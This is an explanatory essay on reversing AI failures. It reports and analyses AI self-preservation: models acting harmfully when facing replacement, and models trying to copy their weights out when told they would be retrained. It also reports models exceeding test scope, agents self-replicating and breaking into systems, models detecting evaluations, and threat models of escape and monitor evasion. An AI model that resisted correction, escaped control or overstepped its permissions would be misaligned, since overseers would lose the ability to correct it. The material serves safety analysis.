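A faulty update can also break the machines that need the rollback. CrowdStrike makes security software for businesses. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers' Windows computers a small update to help it learn about new attack methods, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update made the software read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

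That was long enough to affect an estimated 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). They made up less than 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. GeekWire reported that United Airlines was still warning of delays and disruption the next day.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, and some of the others could download the corrected file when they restarted. But CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) states that some machines crashed before they could download the corrected file. Someone had to start each of those in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations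 were online by 29 July, ten days after the update. This was close to normal, since the number online usually varies by about 1% from week to week.

In the recovery condition, L + R was 78 minutes, because no more machines received the faulty file after that. The repair then took days. An operator should estimate the repair time separately, since a fast response does little to shorten it once the damage is widespread. Suppose a company has 10,000 crashed machines and each needs 15 minutes of a technician's time. The repair takes 2,500 hours, or more than six working days for 50 technicians. If the company had first installed the update on 1% of its machines, the repair would have taken 25 hours, which 50 technicians could finish in half an hour.

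A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually replace it centrally. Models inside cars, robots or phones are more like CrowdStrike's software, because each device needs to receive the correction. A device can keep the previous version on its disk and return to it after, say, three failed starts. This protects against crashes but not against a model that runs smoothly and gives bad advice.

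Even a perfect rollback does not undo effects outside the system, as Lonkar points out about AI agents. For example, the telephone company's customers still needed refunds.

### When the earlier version is worse

The earlier version will have its own flaws, which the update may have been meant to fix. In November 2025, seven lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated people during long conversations, 量子位 reports. A flawless version is rarely available, so the operator has to compare the harms of the two versions, and can sometimes add a safeguard to the old one. From September 2025, OpenAI could pass sensitive conversations to another model even when the user had selected GPT-4o. This probably reduced the risk, but users protested again because they were not getting the model they had chosen.

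A rollback can also reopen a security hole. Suppose the telephone company's old model could be tricked into revealing account details, and the update fixed this. If there is a 1% chance each day that a criminal uses the hole to cause a loss of $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a day. The faulty update's wrong charges come to $48,000 a day, so the company should still return to the old model, then close the hole quickly. If it had put the protection in separate software that checks every request, the protection would work with either model and the rollback would not reopen the hole.

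Some models may resist being replaced. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* reports that some Claude models took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The switch and the stored versions should therefore be out of the model's reach.

Storing many versions of a model costs far less than keeping them running. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which costs $300 a year to store at $25 a terabyte per month. Keeping one large server ready to run it, at $20 an hour, costs about $175,000 a year, and a busy service needs many servers. An operator could keep the previous version running on a small share of its traffic and only store the older ones, though these would take hours or days to bring back.

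Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists, and calls this a low-cost step. Keeping the models available to the public is much more expensive because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it still offers that retired model to paying users, but does not promise to do the same for other retired models. Stored weights also need protection from theft, so every extra copy adds some risk.

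### Working without AI

When no earlier version is safe, or the supplier has failed, people have to take over, and they may do the work less well than they did before they had AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The study compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after.

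| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That would mean about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 1,000 examined. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

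The study does not prove that AI caused the fall, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to it. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The rate with AI was also lower than the earlier rate without it, which suggests something else had changed, perhaps the patients or the workload. Three months is a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive, in which case their performance might recover much faster. A trial that gave AI to half of a large group of doctors, and later tested everyone without it, could separate these explanations.

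If AI did cause the fall in detection rate, occasional practice may not be enough to prevent it. The doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate in those still fell. They may also need regular feedback on what they miss. They could get it by reviewing recorded examinations with known results, which would put no patient at risk.

### Keeping people able to take over

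Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide 1,000 claims a day. One person can decide 20 a day, so replacing the AI would take 50 people. If 150 of each day's claims are urgent, a team of ten could decide all of those and 50 others, leaving 800 a day to wait. At $60,000 each, ten salaries would cost $600,000 a year, compared with $3 million for 50.

The team should decide 200 randomly chosen claims every day without seeing the AI's answers. This keeps its members in practice and gives the insurer a comparison group, which could reveal a bad update much sooner than complaints would. The team can also train new claims handlers. If the insurer waits until its last experienced handler has retired, it may have nobody left to do this.

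Drills show whether the arrangement works. Once a quarter, the insurer could switch the AI off for a day without warning the team, then measure how long the team takes to make its first correct decision and how many mistakes it makes after that. Such a drill would delay about 800 claims by a day, which does little harm if none is urgent. A hospital, however, should use simulated patients for the riskiest parts of its drills.

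The team also needs written procedures, including how to identify urgent claims and how to pay them if the usual software is down. Somebody has to update the procedures whenever the rules change, and a new employee could test them by trying to decide a claim with no other help. The insurer should keep a copy where a failure of its main systems would not affect it.

A second AI supplier can take over far more work than ten people can, but the insurer has to pay for another contract and test every change twice. It should send the second supplier a small share of ordinary claims so that the connection works when needed. The two suppliers may rent the same underlying model or use the same data centre, in which case one fault could stop both. A second supplier also doesn't help staff keep their skills.

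Not every task justifies these expenses. A shop can manage without AI product recommendations for a week, so it can switch them off. An ambulance service that uses AI to send out its crews needs enough trained dispatchers on every shift to take over within minutes.

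## Removing systems that have spread, compared with invasive species

An operator can roll back only the copies of a system that it controls. If other people have downloaded a model, or agents have set up more agents on other people's machines, someone has to find and remove every copy. Nobody has yet had to do this for a growing population of AI agents, but ecologists have records of hundreds of attempts to remove plants, insects and other species that people carried to new places.

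### Arrival, establishment, lag and spread

An invasion begins when people bring a species somewhere new, deliberately or by accident. The species is established once it can maintain its population without further arrivals. It may then remain scarce for years before it spreads, a delay ecologists call the lag. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025) point out in *The impacts of biological invasions* that a species can affect its surroundings at every stage of an invasion.

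A self-copying AI agent would go through similar stages. It would arrive when it first ran on a machine without the owner's consent, and it would be established once it copied itself at least as fast as people removed the copies.

Exponential growth explains part of the lag. If two deer arrive on an island and their number doubles every year, there will be 1,024 after nine years. If nobody notices the deer until there are a thousand, the population will seem to have barely grown for nine years and then exploded, although its growth rate never changed.

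Other lags are longer than this arithmetic can explain. In *Population growth lags in introduced species*, Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021) compared the growth of 36 populations of introduced hoofed animals with the fastest growth their biology would allow. Reindeer on St Matthew Island in Alaska came close to that limit, increasing from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years. Seventeen of the populations grew so much more slowly that Kelly and colleagues classed them as having a prolonged lag. But 28 of the studies they used gave only two counts of the animals, which is too few to distinguish a long pause from steady slow growth.

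Botanists estimate lags from herbarium records, which are dried plants labelled with a place and a date. In three regions of the American upper Midwest, these records show a lag in 197 of 257 cases, where a case is one species in one region. The lags lasted from 3 to 140 years and averaged 47. Records for 3,505 plant species in nine parts of the world show lags in only 35% of cases, averaging 40 years.

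Some of these lags may be delays in detecting the spread, because collectors do not search systematically. Daehler (2009), in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants*, used the records of an arboretum in Hawai'i whose staff looked for escaping plants and reported on them every year for decades. Among 23 species that became pests, woody plants began to spread after an average of 14 years, and the two herbaceous species after an average of five. Plants may spread sooner in the tropics, but Daehler also thinks a lack of direct observation inflated many earlier estimates.

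A change in conditions can end a lag suddenly. Kelly and colleagues give the example of the heath banksia, a shrub that stayed scarce in South Africa for more than 40 years until several fires helped it multiply. An open-weight model could likewise do little harm for a year, until someone writes software that makes it much more capable. A period of little harm after a release is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

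### How often eradication works

In their edited collection *Turning the Tide*, Veitch and Clout (2002) list five conditions for eradicating any population. People must plan properly, commit to finishing, put every member at risk, remove members faster than they reproduce, and prevent new arrivals.

These conditions are easiest to meet when the population is small. Rejmánek and Pitcairn, in a chapter of Veitch and Clout's collection, examined 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. Professionals could usually eradicate an infestation smaller than one hectare. They succeeded with about a third of those between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought eradicating an infestation larger than 1,000 hectares was very unlikely with a realistic budget.

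Within each size group that had any successes, the department had put more work into the infestations it was still fighting than into those it had eradicated. More effort alone does not seem to explain the successes. Some weeds or sites were probably harder to eradicate from the start.

Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, studied 173 campaigns against 94 species of plants, invertebrates and plant diseases around the world, of which 88 succeeded. Campaigns that started within roughly four years of the species' arrival or detection were likely to succeed, and later ones were unlikely to. The success rate was 67% for infestations smaller than 4,905 hectares and 33% for larger ones. Among the larger infestations, 47% of campaigns that started within 11 months succeeded, compared with 15% of later ones.

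The exact limits deserve little weight, because Pluess and colleagues used software that searched 29 factors for the best dividing lines, and another set of campaigns would probably produce different ones. Their earlier, more conventional analysis of 136 campaigns found that only the extent of the infestation was significantly related to success. Delay and extent are hard to separate, since an infestation usually grows while people wait. The researchers also counted campaigns still under way at the end of 2009 as failures, and they left out budgets because they had too little information about them.

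A small area does not guarantee eradication either. Valliere, Parra and Algiers (2026), in *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, revisited 279 plant infestations that staff had treated over nearly 20 years in a national park near Los Angeles. The infestations averaged only half a hectare, but staff had eradicated just 23% of them. The park has many introduced plants, so seeds could probably return from nearby land. Still, about 86% of the infestations had shrunk or disappeared, and more frequent treatment brought larger reductions. An operator that cannot remove every copy of an agent may also be able to keep the number low, but it would have to continue the work indefinitely.

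One successful campaign, against the Asian longhorn beetle in north-eastern Italy, took eleven years. In June 2009 a garden owner in the small town of Cornuda reported a maple infested with the beetle, whose larvae bore into living trees. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* (Marchioro and Faccoli, 2021) describes how teams checked more than 36,000 trees, most of them twice a year, and used climbers to inspect the tallest. At first they felled mainly the infested trees. From 2012 they also felled every susceptible tree within 50 metres of an infested one, and later within 100 metres. They cut down 2,361 trees, about half of them with no sign of the beetle. They found no infested trees after 2015, but the authorities waited until 2020 to declare success.

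People removing AI agents could copy several of these methods. They could wipe machines that shared passwords with an infected one, even if those machines looked clean, and keep searching long after the last discovery. They could also isolate suspect machines from the network, much as campaigns against invasive species ban the movement of possibly infested material. Campaigns with such bans succeeded nearly 90% of the time when the infestation was smaller than 4,905 hectares.

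The number of owners may matter more than the number of machines when removing AI agents. Pluess and colleagues found that 92% of eradication campaigns in greenhouses succeeded, and they suggest that growers have a strong interest in acting quickly. A company could wipe 1,000 of its own servers in a day, much as a grower can clear a greenhouse. If each server had a different owner, somebody would have to persuade or compel all 1,000 owners to wipe them.

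### When a small population dies out

A population can disappear even if nobody removes its last members. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. In some species, living in a group helps so much that a population grows only above a certain size and shrinks below it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. It makes eradication easier, because people only have to push the population below that size.

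Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, built a model to ask whether cooperating AI agents could have such a threshold. They call it a toy theory, intended to make the reasoning clear and not to predict real numbers. In each interval of time, all N agents work together on one attempt to gain more computing power. It succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds κN agents, so κ is the number of new agents for each existing one. Over the same interval, a fraction μ of the existing agents disappear because somebody shuts them down or they run out of resources. On average, the population grows when:

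κ × p(N) > μ

If agents worked separately, the size of the population would not affect its rate of growth or decline. Suppose each agent's attempt succeeds 5% of the time and a success adds half an agent on average (κ = 0.5). The population then gains 2.5% per interval. If it loses 10% per interval, a thousand agents will decline at the same percentage rate as ten.

Cooperation changes this because p(N) rises with N. The model treats an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Each extra level of depth resolves a constant fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail, but it also multiplies the work. If the agents' pooled work grows in proportion to their number, the result is:

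p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × N^(−β)

Here p₁ is a single agent's chance of success and β measures how much cooperation helps. If β is 0.1, doubling the number of agents cuts the chance of failure by about 7%. The population stops shrinking and starts growing at:

N = ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − μ ÷ κ))^(1/β)

With p₁ = 0.05, κ = 0.5, β = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, the threshold is (0.95 ÷ 0.8)^10, or about 6 agents. If defenders double the removal rate to μ = 0.2, the threshold rises to (0.95 ÷ 0.6)^10, or about 99 agents. The table shows the average change per interval.

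| Agents | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Average gain | Net change if 10% disappear | Net change if 20% disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | −7.5% | −17.5% |
| 6 | 21% | 10.3% | +0.3% | −9.7% |
| 50 | 36% | 17.9% | +7.9% | −2.1% |
| 100 | 40% | 20.0% | +10.0% | About 0 |
| 1,000 | 52% | 26.2% | +16.2% | +6.2% |

Fifty agents would grow in number at the lower removal rate and die out at the higher one. Removing 30% per interval would raise the threshold to about 5,700 agents. At 50% or more, no population could grow, because even if every attempt succeeded, the new agents would at most replace those removed.

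The threshold is very sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this kind of task. If β were 0.2 rather than 0.1, the threshold would fall from 99 to 10. Crawley and Tanaka cite tests in which success rose steadily with more computing power or more agents, but those tests used other tasks, such as solving mathematics problems and reproducing software.

Several other assumptions could also fail:

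- The mix of agents stays the same as the population grows.
- Agents share discoveries without getting in one another's way.
- Computing power never becomes scarce, so κ stays constant.
- A large population is no easier to notice than a small one, so μ stays constant too.

If larger populations attracted more attention, losses would rise with size and might stop the growth. The formula also describes only averages. At the threshold of six agents, about four attempts in five fail, so chance could easily wipe out a population slightly above the threshold, and could save one slightly below it. Defenders should therefore aim well below any estimated threshold.

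According to the model, tests on a small group of agents may reveal little about a large one. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they cannot sustain themselves, but a population of the same agents would grow if it exceeded about 463. OpenAI's published tests of groups of agents on security tasks use at most 16, while the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka suggest increasing the number gradually in controlled environments and estimating the threshold again for each new AI model. This is a staged release in which each stage adds agents instead of users.

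### Self-copying in tests

By 2026, AI models could copy themselves between machines under test conditions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working AI model there. Several open-weight models installed copies of themselves in a minority of attempts. In some runs, the new copy then did the same to another machine. One chain of three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

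The success rate on this test rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Both models installed an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights.

The tests left out some of the hardest steps. Air and colleagues gave each agent the address of its target. The target had a single simple weakness and none of the defences a real company would use. Every target also had the specialised chips needed to run the model, which few machines on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to self-copying in the real world.

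These experiments also tested only whether models could spread when told to, and a model that can do this may never try. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had not seen any model spontaneously try to copy itself in its evaluations. In other experiments, though, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after researchers told them they would be replaced or retrained.

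Crawley and Tanaka wrote in October 2026 that nobody had yet observed a population of agents start growing rapidly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July recruited other agents, but OpenAI was already running those on its own systems.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Removing every running agent would still leave the weights on people's disks. When a developer publishes a model's weights, each person who downloads them receives a perfect copy and can make more. Suppose 1,000 people have copies, the developer asks them all to delete the files, and each has a 99% chance of complying. The probability that no copy survives is:

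0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

That is about 1 in 23,000, and one surviving copy can replace all the others. Even if the developer closes its download page, anyone else can open a new one.

People who hold the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose, and Air and colleagues note that this can remove its safety training. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. For most purposes, an open release becomes irreversible when a stranger first downloads the weights, even if the harm comes years later.

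Theft is just as irreversible and harder to assess, partly because the developer may not learn of it for months. Police might seize the thief's computer but could not show that it held the only copy. The thief might sell the weights, use them secretly or publish them, and the developer would have had no chance to test how the model behaves after hostile changes.

Limiting how much data servers can send out can help prevent theft of a model's weights. One of the models that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could send in about 16 minutes. If the servers could send out only one gigabyte a day, the same transfer would take about four months, and staff would have a real chance of noticing it. A busy service would need a higher limit to send its ordinary answers, and the limit would not stop an employee from walking out with the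 weights on a disk.

### Testing before an open release

A developer that cannot recall a model has to test what other people might turn it into. Before OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in a coding environment.

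OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a test of whether an attacker could raise the larger model to the "High" level of capability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the company's own advanced training methods had not done so. The modified model also did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High level.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open-weight models much more capable in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to open models' capabilities in biology, but would not substantially advance those capabilities. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, though it kept the deliberately modified versions private.

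This was a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker would remove the refusals first. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the study covered only two kinds of danger, using 2025 methods. People can apply better methods to the same weights in 2027, so a developer needs to leave a wide margin between the test result and the level it considers dangerous.

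Comparing a new model with other open models has the same weakness as comparing each update only with the one before. Many small increases in danger can each pass and add up to a large one. A fixed limit on capability, like the one in OpenAI's first question, prevents this as long as nobody raises it.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluated seven open and six closed models that were already available by the end of January 2026. It covered five risks: cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-copying. Tests after release can warn defenders and influence the next release, but they come too late to keep a dangerous open model from spreading. Developers could also test for self-copying before release, since Air and colleagues produced it with ordinary open models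 without fine-tuning them for it.

A developer can also stage an open release by hosting the model on the developer's own servers and watching how people use it for several months before publishing the weights. The developer would learn little from this trial about what people could do after changing the weights, so it would still need tests like OpenAI's.

### Reasons to publish weights anyway

The permanence of an open release is also one of its main benefits. The people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o could have kept using it if they had held the weights. A business can keep the exact version it has tested and return to it after a bad update, whatever its supplier decides.

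Defenders benefit from running a model on their own machines. A hospital can use one to search for signs of an attack without sending patients' records to another company. A security team can study an unpatched vulnerability in private, and no supplier can cut off its access during an emergency. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly for faults the developer missed.

Many people already depend on these models. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many AI models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of the service's use in late 2025. OpenRouter's customers may favour open models more than other people do.

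Introduced species, too, can be both useful and harmful. Haubrock and colleagues describe two introduced fish that have stripped Mediterranean reefs of their algal forests but bring in more money than any other catch in Cyprus. People who value a species may resist its removal. Veitch and Clout report that animal ethicists prevented the eradication of a small population of grey squirrels in Italy. Veitch and Clout expect later attempts at control to kill many more squirrels than eradication would have. Users of an open model would have similar reasons to ignore a request to delete it, even if the request was justified.

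These benefits are a good reason to publish a model that would do little harm even after hostile fine-tuning. They are a much weaker reason if a modified version could help someone kill thousands of people, because the developer could provide many of the same benefits by giving selected defenders access or promising to keep old versions available.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike rats, which find their own food, AI agents need electricity and specialised chips that somebody owns, so a cloud company can switch off thousands of machines at once. But it first has to identify the right machines, which can be hard because, as Air and colleagues warn, large file transfers and servers running AI models are routine in the industry. If the company shuts down a whole data centre to be safe, it also stops its customers' legitimate work. Conservationists accept some harm of this kind. Traps set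 for possums on New Zealand's Kapiti Island killed 181 birds, many of them native pigeons, but pigeon numbers later rose as much as sixfold.

AI agents can also spread much faster than invasive species. In northern Italy the longhorn beetle takes 12 to 18 months to complete its life cycle, so three generations take between three and four and a half years. That is about as long as the four-year limit Pluess and colleagues found for starting a campaign. Air and colleagues' agents produced three generations of copies in less than three hours. Organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry figure that Air and colleagues cite. A population of agents that doubled every day would grow about a thousandfold in ten days. The advice to start early still applies, but people would have to prepare the response before the first copy appeared.

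Defenders can also change the environment faster than they can with invasive species. When a software company patches the weakness that agents use to break in, the patch blocks that method on every machine that installs it, while nobody can make a million trees resistant to a beetle overnight. But agents might find another weakness, and many owners install patches late or never.

Stored weights are most like dormant seeds in the soil, which make plants harder to eradicate than most mammals. California's agriculture department revisits a site until it has found no plants for three years in a row. No waiting period would be long enough for weights, because a copy kept on a working disk will run as well after thirty years as on the first day. An Allee effect, in which very small populations grow slowly or die out, would not help either, since anyone with enough computers could start a thousand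 agents from that copy at once.

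## Failures that would end the ability to correct

If someone starts a thousand agents from a stored copy, people can try to remove them. That remedy, like every other described so far, relies on somebody being able to stop the system, restore a backup or send a correction. If a failure took away this ability, nobody could repair that failure or any later one.

### The argument that there is no second try

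In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that trial and error cannot work against such risks, because a single error would leave no chance to apply what was learned. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also counts a collapse of civilisation or an oppressive world order as existential catastrophes if recovery would be impossible. Humanity has no record of existential catastrophes to learn from, and it could not have survived one with its prospects intact.

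Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that researchers can experiment freely on systems too weak to do irreparable harm, but at some point they will run one strong enough to do it. That system has to be safe the first time they run it, which Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't bring back after launch.

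NASA lost the Viking 1 lander on Mars in a similar way in November 1982. Engineers sent it new battery-charging instructions that accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth. Another message might have fixed the mistake, but the lander could no longer receive one.

For AI, the argument needs three premises:

1. The system can prevent people from correcting it, for example by copying itself out of their reach or disabling the tools they would use.
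2. It behaves differently once it can do this.
3. Its earlier failures do not reveal that it will.

If the first premise is false, people can handle the failure like any other. If the second is false, tests on weaker systems are a good guide to stronger ones. If the third is false, developers get a warning they can act on.

The usual argument for the second premise is that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if nobody switches it off. A system with a goal its developers did not intend would therefore do best to cooperate while it is weak and resist correction once it is strong. The shift to resistance could also happen without any planning, because a model trained only in situations where people could stop it has not learned what to do when they can't.

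Such a system could affect all three times in the recovery condition, L + R < P. It could lengthen the detection lag by hiding what it does, lengthen the response time by interfering with attempts to stop it, and bring the point of no return closer by copying itself. Robodebt's faulty calculation ran for more than four years even though it did none of these things.

How much a developer learns from a successful test depends on whether a dangerous model would fail it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would resist correction once it could, and that a safe model always passes the developer's tests. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the 10% to about 2%:

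0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.02

If a dangerous model usually detects the tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 9.5%. Repeating the tests would add little evidence, because a model that detected them once would probably detect them again.

### Replies to the argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that the first critical try has to succeed, but argued that researchers can learn useful things beforehand by deliberately producing small versions of the feared failures and finding out which methods catch them. He also conceded that nothing forces a developer to solve these problems before building something more powerful.

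Another reply is that capabilities develop gradually, so there may be no single critical try. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it had stopped expecting one decisive moment and now saw the first human-level system as one in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the first model that tried to escape correction would probably be bad at it.

Suppose escaping takes five separate steps, and a model that fails at any of them leaves evidence. If it has a 50% chance at each step, it completes all five about 3% of the time, and developers see around 30 failed attempts for every success. At 90% per step it succeeds 59% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 95% of the time. Gradual improvement would therefore produce many visible failures before success became likely, if models try even when they will probably fail. A model that could judge its own chances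 might wait. The success rate also rises so steeply that developers could have only one or two generations of models between "almost never succeeds" and "usually succeeds".

Supporters of releasing AI step by step also argue that developers learn things from its use that nobody would have worked out in theory. OpenAI, for example, added its launch tests for sycophancy only after it released the flattering update to GPT-4o. Users could see that failure and complain about it, but developers learn much less from deployment about behaviour that a system shows only when nobody can stop it.

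### The evidence from 2026

The agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July was the kind of warning that these replies predict. OpenAI called it unprecedented and "an important moment for AI safety" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The press, including Axios in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), called it a "warning shot". People contained the agents, repaired most of the damage and improved their monitoring before any model had done irreparable harm on a large scale.

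The agents were also easy to investigate. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current models are still relatively bad at hiding what they do, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In another OpenAI case that Rein links to, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. But Rein warns that logs and written reasoning are useful only if the agent can't tamper with them.

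Warnings help only if people act on them. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like this one. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* similarly argues that little about the break-in was new, and asks why this one got people's attention. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the break-in implied. Anthropic had described the biased reasoning and recklessness behind its Claude models' break-ins in earlier reports on its models. So milder failures came first and served as warnings, as Christiano would expect, but did not prevent the worse ones.

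One of these incidents happened while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A failure that occurs in about one in five runs is hard to miss, but a test this small would probably not have revealed a rare one.

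Evidence also supports the premise that tests may fail to reveal how a model will behave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes a good result less informative, as in the example where a pass barely changes the 10%. It doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse without this suspicion, since a well-behaved model might have the same suspicion.

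In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating to low, although it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. It considers safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe of either type if the company already knows about a fault in a model, or if the fault appears only in certain situations. For a hidden fault that affects the model's behaviour everywhere, it considers this only "somewhat likely". The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on the report's claim that such a fault is very unlikely to exist. The limitations it lists include that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise tests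 more often than the company believes. If both are true, the replies that capabilities arrive gradually and that small failures give warning would be much weaker.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

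The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. Their agreement is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about later ones, because limited capability stops being a reason for confidence once capabilities grow.

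In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models automating AI research was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

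Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton, who was about to join METR, wants stricter rules for reporting incidents and near misses. One company's disclosure can prompt another to look for similar failures, as OpenAI's prompted Anthropic. Outsiders have also begun to assess the agents that companies use internally before anything goes wrong. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a trial assessment of this kind for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

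### Losing control slowly

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could also lose the ability to correct AI without any system escaping or deceiving anyone. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI takes over more and more of these roles, those institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way, which would be an existential catastrophe even if it took decades.

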